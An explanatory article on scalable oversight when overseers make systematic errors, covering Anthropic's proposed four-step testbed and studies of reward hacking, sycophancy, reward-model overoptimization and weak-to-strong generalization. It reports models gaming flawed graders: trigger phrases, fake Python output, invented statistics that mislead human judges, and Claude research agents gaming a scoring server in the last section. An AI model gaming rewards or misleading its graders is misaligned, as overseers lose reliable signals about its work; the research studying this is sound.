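# Scalable oversight despite systematic overseer errors, a research direction from Anthropic

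## What Anthropic's research direction proposes

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems in ways that keep working once the systems become more capable than the people or programs supervising them. One problem in the field is that overseers can make the same mistakes repeatedly. A model trained under such an overseer can learn to predict the mistakes and earn high scores for wrong answers. Anthropic researchers included this problem in a list of work they hoped others would take up, published in January 2025 according to the index of Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*.

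Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* has no individual byline. The company's Alignment Science team, which works on preventing catastrophes from future AI systems, compiled the list by asking members to describe open problems they thought important and then sorting the replies into broad categories. The team calls the list "more of a tasting menu" and doesn't claim that it is complete. The team does research in some of the areas but lacks the capacity to invest in many of the others, so it warns readers not to treat the post as a list of its current projects. The subsection on systematic errors consists of a few paragraphs and a four-step recipe for experiments, and it reports no results.

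### Training on feedback

Developers shape language models partly through feedback. The model attempts a task, a judge scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The judges are often people. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes training a model on human raters' preferences about its outputs. A judge can also be a program, such as a set of tests for computer code, or another model. In every case, the algorithm uses only the score and has no access to what the judge was trying to measure.

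Machine learning traditionally assumes that the score is correct, which is reasonable where people can reliably tell good outputs from bad ones. Anthropic expects this assumption to become hard to maintain for tasks at or beyond the frontier of human knowledge, and names three difficulties. Oversight may be noisy, because experts disagree about the solution even when they agree that a correct one exists. It may contain systematic errors, for example because human overseers repeatedly make the same kinds of mistakes. It may also be too expensive to obtain in quantity, if each score requires a specialist's time or a laboratory experiment. The team considers oversight hardest when the errors are systematic and the model is capable enough to learn to exploit them.

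### The student and the less intelligent teacher

The post illustrates this with a student who takes tests written by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to write answers that get high grades even though the student knows they are flawed.

In the post's notation, R* is the true reward, the score an answer deserves, and nobody has access to it. R is the proxy reward, the score the answer gets. If fallible annotators do the grading, R is based on which answers they judge correct, rather than which answers are correct, as R* is. M is the model in training, the student in the analogy.

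Suppose annotators give 1 to an answer they believe and 0 to one they don't, and they tend to believe any wrong answer that comes with a confident derivation. When they do, R is 1 and R* is 0, so R − R* is 1. Suppose they also share a misconception from an old textbook and reject right answers that contradict it. On those right answers, R − R* is −1. On all other answers, the two scores are equal.

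A model can do little with the difference between R and R* unless it can predict where they differ. A model that can predict this can earn reward without solving the problem. When a question is too hard for M, it can still earn reward by confidently deriving a wrong answer. When a question touches the annotators' misconception, M knows the right answer but loses reward by giving it. The post therefore emphasizes whether M can model R − R*, which for human overseers amounts to a good understanding of human error. Training such a model on R may produce answers that look correct to the overseer but are not M's best guess.

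The team acknowledges that the gap does not always matter. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that under a common family of training algorithms, some reward errors are harmless or even speed up learning. The team is worried about the errors that M can find and use.

Anthropic wants techniques that use access to M to build a new proxy, R′, that is closer to R* than R is. The subsection does not commit to a method. Looking to M for help makes some sense, because a model that understands where its overseer goes wrong has information the overseer lacks. The main difficulty is whether anyone can get that information out of M when R rewards M for using it in other ways.

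Three related proposals in the post address the same problem. Recursive oversight builds R′ with the help of AI assistants, for instance by having models argue against each other, and then repeats the process to improve it further. Work on generalization leaves R as it is and relies on M to learn the intended task anyway, either from flawed labels or from good labels on easy tasks. Work on honesty looks inside M for signs that it believes what it is saying, so that nobody has to know the right answer.

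### The four-step testbed

Since R* is out of reach in the situations that matter, nobody can directly measure how far a model has drifted from it. The team's answer is to start from a task where R* is available and spoil it on purpose. Anthropic suggests four steps:

1. Introduce systematic errors into R* to get a training signal R.
2. Make sure that M understands the errors, for example with a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the conversation) that explains some of them.
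3. Train M on R, possibly after applying an oversight technique. Examples are adding debate to R, or training only on episodes where R is very likely to be correct.
4. Score M on R*.

Explaining the errors to M makes a good result easier to interpret. Without the explanation, truthful answers from M could mean either that the technique worked or that M never noticed there was anything to exploit. Today's models may miss flaws in the signal that later ones would find, and the explanation lets a present-day model stand in for a later one. The relevant comparison is between M trained on plain R and M trained on R with the technique, both graded on the original R*.

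### A worked case: flattery about sums

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra et al., 2026) reports an experiment that fits this pattern closely, though it does not cite the post. The method adds to each training prompt a short description of how the evaluator will judge the response. After training, the developer replaces this with a description of a better evaluator than any that was available, and hopes the model behaves accordingly.

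The task is about sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A user presents a one-digit addition problem with a proposed answer, which is wrong half the time, and the model may reply only that the user is correct or incorrect. Harris and colleagues control the evaluator's suggestibility with a number s, which sets how much reward the model receives for agreeing with a wrong sum.

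| User's sum | Model's verdict | Reward | At s = 0 | At s = 0.6 | At s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | "incorrect" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| wrong | "correct" | s | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| right | "correct" | the larger of 1 and s | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| right | "incorrect" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At s = 0 the reward tracks the truth, so that column can serve as R*. The planted error grows with s. At s = 1.2, agreeing with a wrong sum earns a higher reward (1.2) than giving the correct one (1). Harris and colleagues varied s between 0.5 and 1.5 during training and held back all values below 0.5, to imitate a developer who never has a fully reliable overseer.

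M gets information about the errors from a line at the top of the user's prompt, which gives the suggestibility as a percentage of the maximum (an s of 1.2 appears as 80%). The researchers used reinforcement learning to train three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model: one with no label, one with true labels, and one with shuffled labels unrelated to the actual s. They included the shuffled version to check whether any benefit comes from the information in the label or just from the extra text. At test time they set the label to 0% and counted correct verdicts, which amounts to scoring on R*.

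| Model | Wrong sums accepted, as a share of all answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with true labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The paper calls the middle column the false-positive rate. *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training*, an earlier forum post on the work by the same team, defines this rate as a percentage of all responses. Only half the sums are wrong, so a rate of 47.9% means the model without labels accepted about 96% of the wrong sums it saw. With true labels, that share falls to about 43%.

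Harris and colleagues averaged over nine runs of each version, each with a different random seed. With true labels, the model learned to follow the label strongly in six runs and remained sycophantic, as it was at the start, in the other three. If those three stayed near the starting level, the model must have accepted wrong sums in about 9% of its answers in the successful six. So the method mostly either works well or does nothing, and someone using it would need a way to tell which had happened. According to the forum account, the result also depended heavily on tuning, including whether the label was in bold type.

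The untrained model was already about as sycophantic as it could be, so the experiment shows that training without labels failed to remove existing sycophancy, not that a truthful model learned to exploit R. The reward rule may explain this. Over the training range s averages 1.0, so agreeing with a wrong sum earns exactly the same reward on average as telling the truth. Only a model that can see s does better by checking the sum. Its best policy is to agree with wrong sums when the label is above 67% and to tell the truth when it is below.

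That policy also shows how this method differs from Anthropic's recipe. In the recipe, M's knowledge of the errors is meant to make the test hard, whereas Harris and colleagues use that knowledge as the remedy, because it lets M adjust its flattery to the label instead of flattering every evaluator. The trained models still flattered, accepting more wrong sums as the label described a more suggestible evaluator. The method also has no R′, since the scores are as bad at the end as at the beginning.

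The case for the method depends on the claim that describing one's feedback accurately is easier than giving accurate feedback. One obvious objection is that the descriptions will also contain errors, which M may learn to exploit. Harris and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that the method only has to reduce the problem, not eliminate it. They are less sure whether a model would believe in an evaluator much better than any it has encountered. They expect models to take such descriptions somewhat seriously, because even a doubtful description is better than none, but they say the question needs more work. For very capable models, this seems a more serious problem than errors in the descriptions, because such models would have better grounds for doubt.

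In a companion experiment, the researchers trained a different small model on politically slanted responses, each labelled with its slant, then asked it for responses under an "unbiased" label not used in training. An AI grader rated 64.8% of these responses even-handed, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same data without labels and 82.0% for the original model. The labels therefore recovered a little under half of the even-handedness lost in the slanted training. This would be useful to a developer only if the training data also taught the model something useful.

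### Planted errors and human ones

A single number describes the evaluator in the addition experiment, but human overseers are harder to summarize. UK AISI lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic error in their judgments, and most raters presumably have several of these at once. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, counts plural and contested values among the bottlenecks in human supervision. The testbed cannot represent plural or contested values because it begins with a single R* that everyone accepts. A technique that copes with one planted rule may fail on a mixture of human errors and disagreements. But the planted rule could also be the harder case, because a rule short enough to explain in a prompt is easy to exploit, and M might never piece together a scattered set of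 human quirks.

The prompt also gives M knowledge that it would otherwise have to infer from which answers earned reward. Models do seem able to infer it. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a study of coding tasks, measured whether models could predict what a flawed evaluator would accept. In one of its environments, visible reward hacking appeared only once direct probing also found measurable signs that the model had learned about the evaluator and how to exploit it. This fits Anthropic's assumption that exploitation depends on M understanding the error. The study also found that safety behaviour can partly suppress the hacking while the knowledge remains, so a model that has read about R's errors and doesn't exploit them in a testbed may still understand them.

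Knowledge that M picks up by itself is also harder to manage than knowledge from a prompt. Harris and colleagues could change the evaluator their model responded to by editing one line of text. If a model works out its overseer's weaknesses during training, that knowledge is stored in its parameters. The developer can't change it by editing a line of text and may not know what the model has learned.

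## Why systematic errors do more damage than random ones

### Errors that average out

Suppose a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but flips its verdict at random with probability p. A right answer then earns 1 − p on average and a wrong answer earns p. With the true reward R* equal to 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the expected reward is

p + (1 − 2p)R*.

If p is 0.2, right answers receive an average reward of 0.8 and wrong ones receive 0.2. As long as p is below one half, right answers receive more reward on average, and the model can't raise a wrong answer's expected reward above p by writing it differently. The flips narrow the gap in average reward, so the model needs more attempts to detect it, but they don't change what the model should learn.

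Real graders rarely err equally in both directions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, gives a formula that covers unequal errors. If the grader accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of right ones, the expected reward is a + (1 − a − b)R*, where R* is the expected reward under a perfect grader. The constant a drops out when the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same question, so the speed of learning depends on 1 − a − b. In one experiment the synthesis covers, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, against 75.85% with clean rewards. The formula is only a guide, though, because Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30% flips, where the formula predicts only slow learning.

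Averaging over raters also relies on their errors being independent. Five raters who each err independently on 20% of items produce a wrong majority on about 5.8% of them. If all five err on the same 20%, the majority is still wrong on 20%, and five hundred raters with the same errors would do no better. AI judges seem to be closer to the second case. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier models acting as judges amount to about two independent votes.

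Neural networks can tolerate very many labelling errors when the errors are independent. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Only about 11 in 101 labels were right, compared with 10.1 by chance, yet the best network still classified over 90% of test digits correctly. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that, with enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy if errors are spread evenly across all classes and the probability of a wrong label stays below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten digits, that limit is 90%.

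This is the basis of an objection to worrying about overseer errors. If a network can learn digits from labels that are mostly wrong, human mistakes might only make a future model slightly less accurate. The usual reply is that human mistakes are of a different kind. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, discusses a claim from Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". In Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, a wrong label could depend on which digit the image showed but not on anything else about the image. Even when they skewed the wrong labels towards particular digits, the correct label had to remain the most common one. A labeller who reads every seven with a crossbar as a one breaks that condition for crossed sevens. A network that fits the labels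 well will call them ones, and more labels from the same person will only reinforce the mistake.

Systematic errors survive averaging, but that doesn't mean they do much damage. If crossed sevens are consistently mislabeled and make up 1.5% of the digits, the network loses only 1.5 points of accuracy. The problem is worse in reinforcement learning because the model produces the answers that the overseer grades. Unlike a digit classifier, which has no influence over how many crossed sevens it is given, a model in training can write more of the answers that its overseer gets wrong.

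### How a small error grows

In an invented example, a grader judges every answer correctly, except that it accepts anything with a citation. The model knows the answers to 70% of the questions and at first adds a citation to 5% of its answers, whether or not they are right. The grader errs only on answers that are both wrong and cited, so 1.5% of its verdicts are wrong. It looks much better than a grader that flips 20% of its verdicts at random.

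When the model can't answer a question, its attempt scores 1 with a citation and 0 without one, so training makes citations more common. A model that always cites scores 1.0 on average, compared with 0.7 for one that never does. Once the model always cites, 30% of the grader's verdicts are wrong, and the model would gain nothing by learning the material it doesn't know, because its wrong answers already get full marks. The random grader would be wrong 20% of the time, but it would still give right answers higher scores on average. The model can learn to always cite without understanding the grader or intending to deceive it.

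### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on this question in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, so a program could always compute the right answer. They trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with a grader that contained a planted error, and tracked the true score separately. The design is close to Anthropic's testbed, except that nobody told the models about the errors.

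Afterwards they tested each model on 500 new problems. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that were correct.

| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers, at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
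| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. In a delay, the model learns more slowly but ends up near the clean result. In a plateau, it improves but stalls well short of that result. In a collapse, its true score falls, sometimes to almost nothing. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly caused delay. OLMo was a partial exception, finishing 13.5 points below the clean result when the grader rejected half of its right answers at random.

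False negatives do limited harm because wrong answers still get no reward. A model that loses reward for one format can switch to another, but it still has to get the sum right. This held even for a grader that rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to get past the language detector with repetitive English words, and both kept improving at arithmetic. A model can't always work around the error, though. If a grader rejects every answer in some subject, the model gets no reward for learning that subject.

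A false positive rewards the model for a wrong answer. When the grader accepted near misses, it passed almost every wrong answer by about step 50. The training algorithm learns from differences between attempts at the same problem, so once nearly all of them earned a reward of 1, it had little left to learn from. Training also plateaued with the keyword "Certainly", where the model opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", the model began writing Python-like code followed by a made-up output, since nothing ran the code, and training then rewarded this habit even though it produced wrong answers.

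To measure this difference, the researchers define the conditional advantage C(t) of a trigger t. They first give each attempt a true advantage A*, calculated by subtracting the average true score for attempts at the same problem from the attempt's own true score, then dividing the result by the standard deviation of those scores. C(t) is the mean of A* over all attempts that contain the trigger. It is positive if attempts with the trigger tend to be better than the others and negative if they tend to be worse. In the citation example, C(t) is zero because citing has no bearing on correctness, so one would expect a plateau.

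They then repeated the experiment on OLMo with many different phrases as triggers. Four of these illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase that guarantees acceptance | Frequency at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

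Rewarding a common phrase that correlated with bad answers did severe damage. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions over and over. Rewarding a rarer phrase that correlated with bad answers did little damage, because correct answers also earned reward and mostly didn't contain the phrase, so it became even rarer. When the rewarded phrase correlated with good answers, both became more common and performance plateaued.

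A developer who measured the grader's error rate before training would have missed most of this. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues had the grader accept near misses on only one side of the correct answer, which halved the accepted range. The new grader made fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, apparently because the grader now pushed the model to guess consistently too high or too low. The damage also depends on the model. An instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during training, so it was unharmed by the grader that ruined the other two models.

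Using a correct grader at one step in ten was enough to turn plateaus into something like delays, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step. Even the models this helped mostly kept producing the trigger. They learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, so the faulty grader accepted everything and only the correct one still provided a training signal. For tasks where nobody has R*, using a correct grader at even one step in ten may be impossible.

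The pattern held across three random seeds and on a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. But the results may overstate the danger from human overseers, because each planted rule applied every time, while a human bias, such as being impressed by citations, presumably applies only some of the time. When the "python" rule applied only half the time, the models didn't exploit it.

### Faults in real test suites

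Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied naturally occurring grader errors. MBPP is a collection of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and these tests consistently accept certain wrong programs. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 exercises, once with the original tests as the grader and once with the extended tests, keeping everything else equal. Zhang preregistered the main analysis, under which the original tests would count as tolerable if the data could rule out an average loss of 1.5 points or more on held-out exercises.

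They met that standard. Models trained on the original tests received 8.37 points more training reward but scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out exercises, with an upper bound of 0.75 on that gap. The share of reward going to programs that failed the extended tests didn't grow during training. Nor did it grow in 800-step runs on two other small models, although for one of them the experiment would probably have missed a rise of about four points.

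Only part of the extra reward went to bad code. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, and confirmed that 47.57% were wrong. Others failed for reasons such as faults in the extended tests. On most exercises where wrong programs kept earning reward, the models had made the same mistakes before training. Zhang therefore thinks that training selected existing errors, and found no sign that the models had learned to look for weak tests.

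Gupta and Joshi reconcile this with the arithmetic results by arguing that the damage depends less on how often a grader errs than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. The word "python" worked on every problem, so a model could learn to use it as a general habit. A gap in the tests for one exercise lets through only particular wrong programs for that exercise, so exploiting it doesn't help on the next. This probably explains much of the difference, but there are more mundane explanations too. Zhang's models gained less than 3 points on held-out MBPP exercises under either grader, compared with 65 points or more in the clean arithmetic runs, so a bad grader had much less learning to disrupt. Zhang's models were also very small, and Zhang makes no claim about larger ones.

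Graders can have exploitable errors even when nobody has sabotaged them. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI judge that tended to accept answers opening with stock reasoning phrases. A model trained against it came to produce "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of its outputs. With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers. But the evidence is narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in the synthesis that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

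If the damage from an error depends on how exploitable it is, the two annotator errors in the earlier example of R and R* should have different effects. A model can include a confident derivation in its answer to any question, so annotators' bias toward confidence is like the "python" rule. A misconception from an old textbook affects only questions related to it, and the damage might stay bounded.

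### Earlier work on misspecified rewards

Well before these experiments, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied whether more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations, covering road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game, and varied the agents' size, training time and other resources. The true reward fell under five of the nine flawed rewards, and in four of those cases it dropped suddenly as the agents grew. In the traffic simulation, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small agents merged onto the motorway normally, but larger ones stopped at the entrance, which kept the main road fast and left the waiting passengers stuck. Most of the flawed rewards were strongly correlated with the true ones, but this didn't prevent the exploitation.

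Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same effect in language models. A reward model is a network that learns to predict human preferences and then does the grading in their place. Gao and colleagues let one large reward model stand in for the truth, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimized against the imitations. The true score rose at first and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one the imitation scored highest, the true score followed

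d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the outputs have moved from the model's starting behaviour (the square root of a quantity called KL divergence), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks at d = α/2β, and beyond α/β the outputs are worse than they were at the start. For reinforcement learning the fitted curve was d(α − β log d), which also rises and falls.

The fall is hard to explain by random error. Gao and colleagues consider a case where the imitation's score is the true score X plus independent noise Z, with X and Z both normally distributed. For each extra point of imitation score, the true score would then rise by Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) points on average. That fraction is between zero and one, so the true score would rise more slowly than the imitation's score but would not fall. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to reward models that fail on unfamiliar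 answers. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model overoptimized about as much as a 1.2-billion-parameter one. This result seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results on capability, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, while Pan and colleagues varied model size by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the trends may not hold for models that can.

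Follow-up work found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and finds that correcting for length doesn't eliminate it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues never found a clear law for the effect of the amount of preference data. The later studies in Gupta and Joshi's synthesis give mixed results on the effect of capability. Shortcut use rose with reasoning effort and longer training on one set of logic puzzles, but Llama-3.1-8B hacked little even after training on examples of hacking, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

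Both 2022 papers used artificial stand-ins for the truth and left out human judgment. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) included it in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training on human preferences, to train 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They then asked 45 people to judge the results, giving them three minutes per question or ten minutes per program.

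| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built from judgments of this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model built from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, for instance by inventing statistics and making more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges thought to write. The judges spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so they weren't putting in less effort. When the researchers trained on the true reward, correctness improved and the wrong answers misled people much less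 often, which suggests that the flaws in the reward were the cause. It is unclear how far this applies to judges with more time, since people without a time limit produced the correct answers to the reading questions.

The programming reward resembles Zhang's weak tests, and in both studies the models' real ability hardly changed. But Zhang measured only whether programs worked, which would not show whether the wrong ones had become harder for people to catch.

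Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. A similar probe had picked out the flawed programs of a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, but on their own models it did little better than chance. This result is relevant to Anthropic's testbed, where the errors in the reward are deliberate but the model develops its own way of exploiting them, much as Wen and colleagues' models did. Explaining the errors in a system prompt makes the setup more artificial, and a detector that works in that setup might still miss exploitation that a model developed by itself.

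## Whether a model can learn past its overseer's errors

Training on flawed labels doesn't necessarily produce a flawed model. A large language model may already have learned more about a task than the person labelling its answers knows, in which case the labels only need to indicate which task to do. Researchers hope the model will then do the task properly, without reproducing the labeller's mistakes.

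### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this hope at OpenAI by letting a small language model stand in for the human overseer and a large one for a future, more capable model. They trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, which it did with some mistakes. They then trained the large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. They scored the student by the performance gap recovered:

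(student − weak) / (ceiling − weak).

If the small model gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the student has recovered half of the gap, a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did not lower the student's accuracy.

Students almost always beat their supervisors, but by widely varying amounts. On 22 language tasks, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap when the smallest model supervised it. Burns and colleagues raised this to nearly 80% by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for confident predictions, including ones that contradict the label. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, students usually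 recovered only about 10%. The last result is the most worrying for oversight, because models trained on that task grade responses in RLHF.

### Errors the student can predict

The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the end of the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 points of the gap on the language tasks, but a developer needs correct labels to identify that moment.

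Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues warn that this trend may not hold for human errors. Language models don't learn to predict a small model's errors during pretraining, but they do learn from an enormous amount of human writing. A future model will therefore probably be very good at predicting what people think, including where they are mistaken.

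The researchers compared labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different ways. In one experiment, they trained simple classifiers on labels with random errors, and the classifiers became much more accurate than the labels. When the labels came from a supervisor built so that the classifiers could reproduce its answers exactly, the classifiers were hardly more accurate than the supervisor.

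They also made copying trivial for full language models by adding a sentence stating the supervisor's verdict to every prompt. The table shows the average share of the gap that students recovered.

| Training method | Ordinary prompts | Prompts that state the supervisor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Plain training on weak labels | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the confidence term | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

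Nearly all of the benefit disappeared, even though the labels were as accurate as before. This setup is harsher than the second step of Anthropic's testbed because these students could read the overseer's answer to each question instead of a description of some of its errors.

### Which errors a student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly which errors pass from supervisor to student in a simple mathematical setting. The student is linear, so it can represent only certain patterns, and training matches it to its labels as closely as those patterns allow. For example, if someone fits a straight line to measurements that are all one unit too high, the line will also be one unit too high. If the errors alternate rapidly between too high and too low, the line can't follow them and mostly passes through the middle.

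Write the supervisor's label as f + e, where f is the truth and e is the error. The error splits into a part the student can represent, e₁, and a part it can't, e₂. Let A be the squared error the student would have even with perfect labels, because some of the truth is also beyond what it can represent. Then

supervisor's squared error = |e₁|² + |e₂|²

student's squared error = |e₁|² + A.

The student copies e₁ in full and filters out e₂, so it beats its supervisor only if |e₂|² is greater than A. Li and Cai give an example in which A is 2 and the supervisor's squared error is 5.

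| Error the student can represent | Error it can't represent | Supervisor's total | Student's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

The two supervisors are equally accurate, but one produces a student better than itself and the other a student that is worse.

It seems to follow that a student able to represent human error will copy it. If the student can represent everything, A and e₂ are both zero and the student ends up with exactly its supervisor's error. This inference rests on a theory of linear students that Li and Cai tested only on synthetic data, and it seems to conflict with the finding that larger students copied fewer errors. The two probably differ because the theory describes what a student learns from unlimited data, a case in which Burns and colleagues also expect perfect imitation. Real students see limited data and learn some patterns sooner than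 others, so they can do well if the task is easier for them to learn than the errors are. That was apparently true of small models' errors on many language tasks, but it may not be true of human errors.

### Errors that supervisors share

Comparing several supervisors' judgments can't reveal an error that all of them make. Suppose three graders each give two extra points to essays that sound confident. Three unbiased graders would give the same scores if confidence really were worth two points, so comparing the scores can't show whether the graders are biased. In Li and Cai's notation, adding any quantity h to the truth and subtracting it from every supervisor's error leaves all the labels unchanged.

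The missing information can reverse the decision whether to train on a supervisor's labels. Li and Cai construct two situations with the same supervisors, labels and trained students, but different correct answers. Training a student on the first supervisor's labels reduces squared error by 3 in one situation and increases it by 1 in the other. Without any correct labels, any procedure for telling whether training helped will be right at most half the time in at least one of the two situations.

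A few correct labels may be enough to decide how much weight to give each supervisor, because with m supervisors the developer has to estimate at most m − 1 unknowns, however complex the student is. But if all the supervisors make the same error to the same degree, every weighted average of their labels contains that error. The nine AI judges that amounted to about two independent votes presumably shared many errors of this kind.

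### When the mix of cases changes

A supervisor can also learn a systematic error from its training data. For example, most photographs of cows show pastures and most photographs of camels show deserts, so a classifier may learn to rely on the background. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies a weak teacher that learns from data containing some unusual cases, such as cows in deserts, and then labels new data for a stronger student. If the share of unusual cases is the same in the teacher's training data and the new data, the paper's theory guarantees that the student will beat the teacher, given enough labels. If the shares differ, the student may not beat the teacher even with unlimited labels, and the benefit tends to shrink as the difference grows.

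This result depends on the assumption that the student separates animals from backgrounds better than the teacher does, and so has less capacity to reproduce the teacher's mistakes. As a remedy, Liu and colleagues also propose training the student a second time on only the examples where it is most confident. This improved results consistently across ten pairs of models on image benchmarks. It would presumably help less with mistakes the student had learned to make confidently.

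### Filtering labels and automating the search

Other researchers try to discard the bad labels before training, which is one of the techniques Anthropic suggests for its testbed. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict from the weak teacher's internal activity whether each of its labels is right. They keep only the highest-scoring labels.

In one case, a teacher with 1 billion parameters answered 43.1% of general-knowledge questions correctly, and its student, with 13 billion, answered 73.8% before any training. Training on a random selection of the teacher's labels raised the student's score to 74.7%, and training on the filtered labels raised it to 80.9%, close to the 81.2% it reached with correct labels. The filter has to learn from correct labels, although these can come from a different benchmark. The filter worked less well when the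 researchers moved it to another kind of task, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. Nobody can read a human annotator's internal activity in this way, so a filter for human labels would need other evidence.

Anthropic has also automated the search for better training methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, tested them and shared their findings. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. Two human researchers had spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. After five more days and about $18,000, the Claude models had recovered 0.97 of it.

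The best method also recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, neither of which the Claude models had used while developing it. But the method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic suggests the trial may have been too simple, since it used one method and a basic scoring procedure. Anthropic also notes that automated researchers tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and datasets they work with.

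The search also relied on a server that calculated the performance gap recovered for every idea, and this calculation requires correct labels. Some of the Claude models tried to game that score. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it had the student choose that answer, bypassing the teacher. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries.

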